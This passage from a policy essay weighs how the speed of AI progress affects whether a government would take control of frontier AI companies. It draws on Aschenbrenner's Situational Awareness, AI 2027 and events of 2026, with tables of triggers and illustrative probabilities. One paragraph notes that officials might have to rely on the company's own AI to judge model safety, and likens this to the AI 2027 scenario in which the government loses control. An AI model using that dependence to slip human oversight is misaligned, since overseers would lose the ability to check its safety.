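| Weapons uplift | Trials can inform rules | Harder to prove, perhaps overtaken by other triggers |
| Theft of model weights | A serious loss that officials may discover in time | More harmful, but discovery may come too late |
| Military use | Contract disputes and gradual dependence | Disputes matter less; compulsion or war becomes likelier |
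| Automated AI research | A trend that outsiders can measure, with a delay | Nearly certain, least visible |
| Major incidents | A series that builds pressure | Fewer in public, possibly worse |

If AI progress is slow, observers could often tell which trigger led to which measure. In a fast takeoff, several triggers could occur within weeks of each other, and an official might cite whichever one was easiest to explain.

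### Whether a fast takeoff makes a takeover likelier

Aschenbrenner thinks the speed of AI progress affects the case for government control. In Situational Awareness, he accepts that regulation might suit a world where AI develops slowly, but compares managing an intelligence explosion to fighting a war, because leaders would have to make life-or-death choices on unclear data while the situation changed every week. He also doubts that a democracy would leave a chief executive in command of what might be the most powerful weapon in the world, and writes that if a company built superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in".

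This is a good argument about the government's motive, but it is less informative about whether the government could act in time. Aschenbrenner wants officials to recognize the stakes a couple of years before the intelligence explosion, to improve security and build a working merged laboratory. He concedes that if they step in only at the very end, the result will be far more chaotic and spies will already have taken the secrets and weights. His forecast therefore combines a fast explosion with a period of warning beforehand. If the warning period is also short, there is no time to set up his project.

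The government could take legal control in a day, as the Navy did with radio stations in 1917. But the Navy already had its own radio operators and network. No agency has a spare team that could run a frontier AI company, and by then the company's AI might be doing most of the research. Officials would have to rely on that AI, or on the few employees who understood it, to judge whether the next model was safe. The government loses control in roughly this way in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

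Alexander expects as fast a takeoff as any of these writers, but he doesn't predict full nationalization. He thinks AI companies will end up under close security supervision, in the same category as uranium miners. He notes that the national security agencies would have a chance to object to an unsafe AI, but he doubts they would object.

A government takeover requires both enough fear and enough time, and faster AI progress increases fear but leaves less time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in a slow takeoff officials have a 20% chance of becoming frightened enough to take over and, if they do, a 90% chance of managing it. The overall chance is 18%. At a middling speed, with 60% for each, it is 36%. In a very fast takeoff, with a 90% chance of sufficient fear but only a 20% chance of acting in time, it is 18% again. Nobody knows the real values, but faster progress probably doesn't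 always make a takeover more likely. A takeoff lasting two or three years may be the most favorable to a state-run project, because it is alarming but leaves time to approve a budget, find a site and pass a law.

A very fast takeoff favors blunter measures, because an order to stop a training run or shut off a model needs only an existing power and someone willing to use it. Such an order could also slow the takeoff, so the pace of progress depends partly on what governments and companies do. Lifland and colleagues want the companies to pause together and governments to follow with an international agreement.

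### Which pattern 2026 resembled

The government's visible actions in 2026 mostly fit a slow takeoff. It responded to several modest alarms with limited measures, reversed the strongest of them within weeks, and gave civilian and security bodies overlapping roles. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* compares his predictions with events up to 21 May. Most of the technology and infrastructure predictions it examined had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones had not, or had gone the other way. The companies hadn't merged, Congress hadn't appropriated trillions, and export controls had loosened. Some of his deadlines run to 2028 or later, and the government became more active in June. Still, the comparison is evidence that rapid progress alone doesn't get the government involved on the schedule he expected.

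Information spread in a way that looked more like a fast takeoff, with a small number of officials and executives knowing much more than everyone else. A private warning led to the June ban, a secret document set the rules for testing, and the clearest evidence of acceleration came from unreleased models.

The government also got faster when it used existing powers and groups. It took four months to produce the framework but issued the October reporting order one day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa applications. If that continues, L could shrink along with d for simple orders, though not for anything that requires a new law or laboratory.
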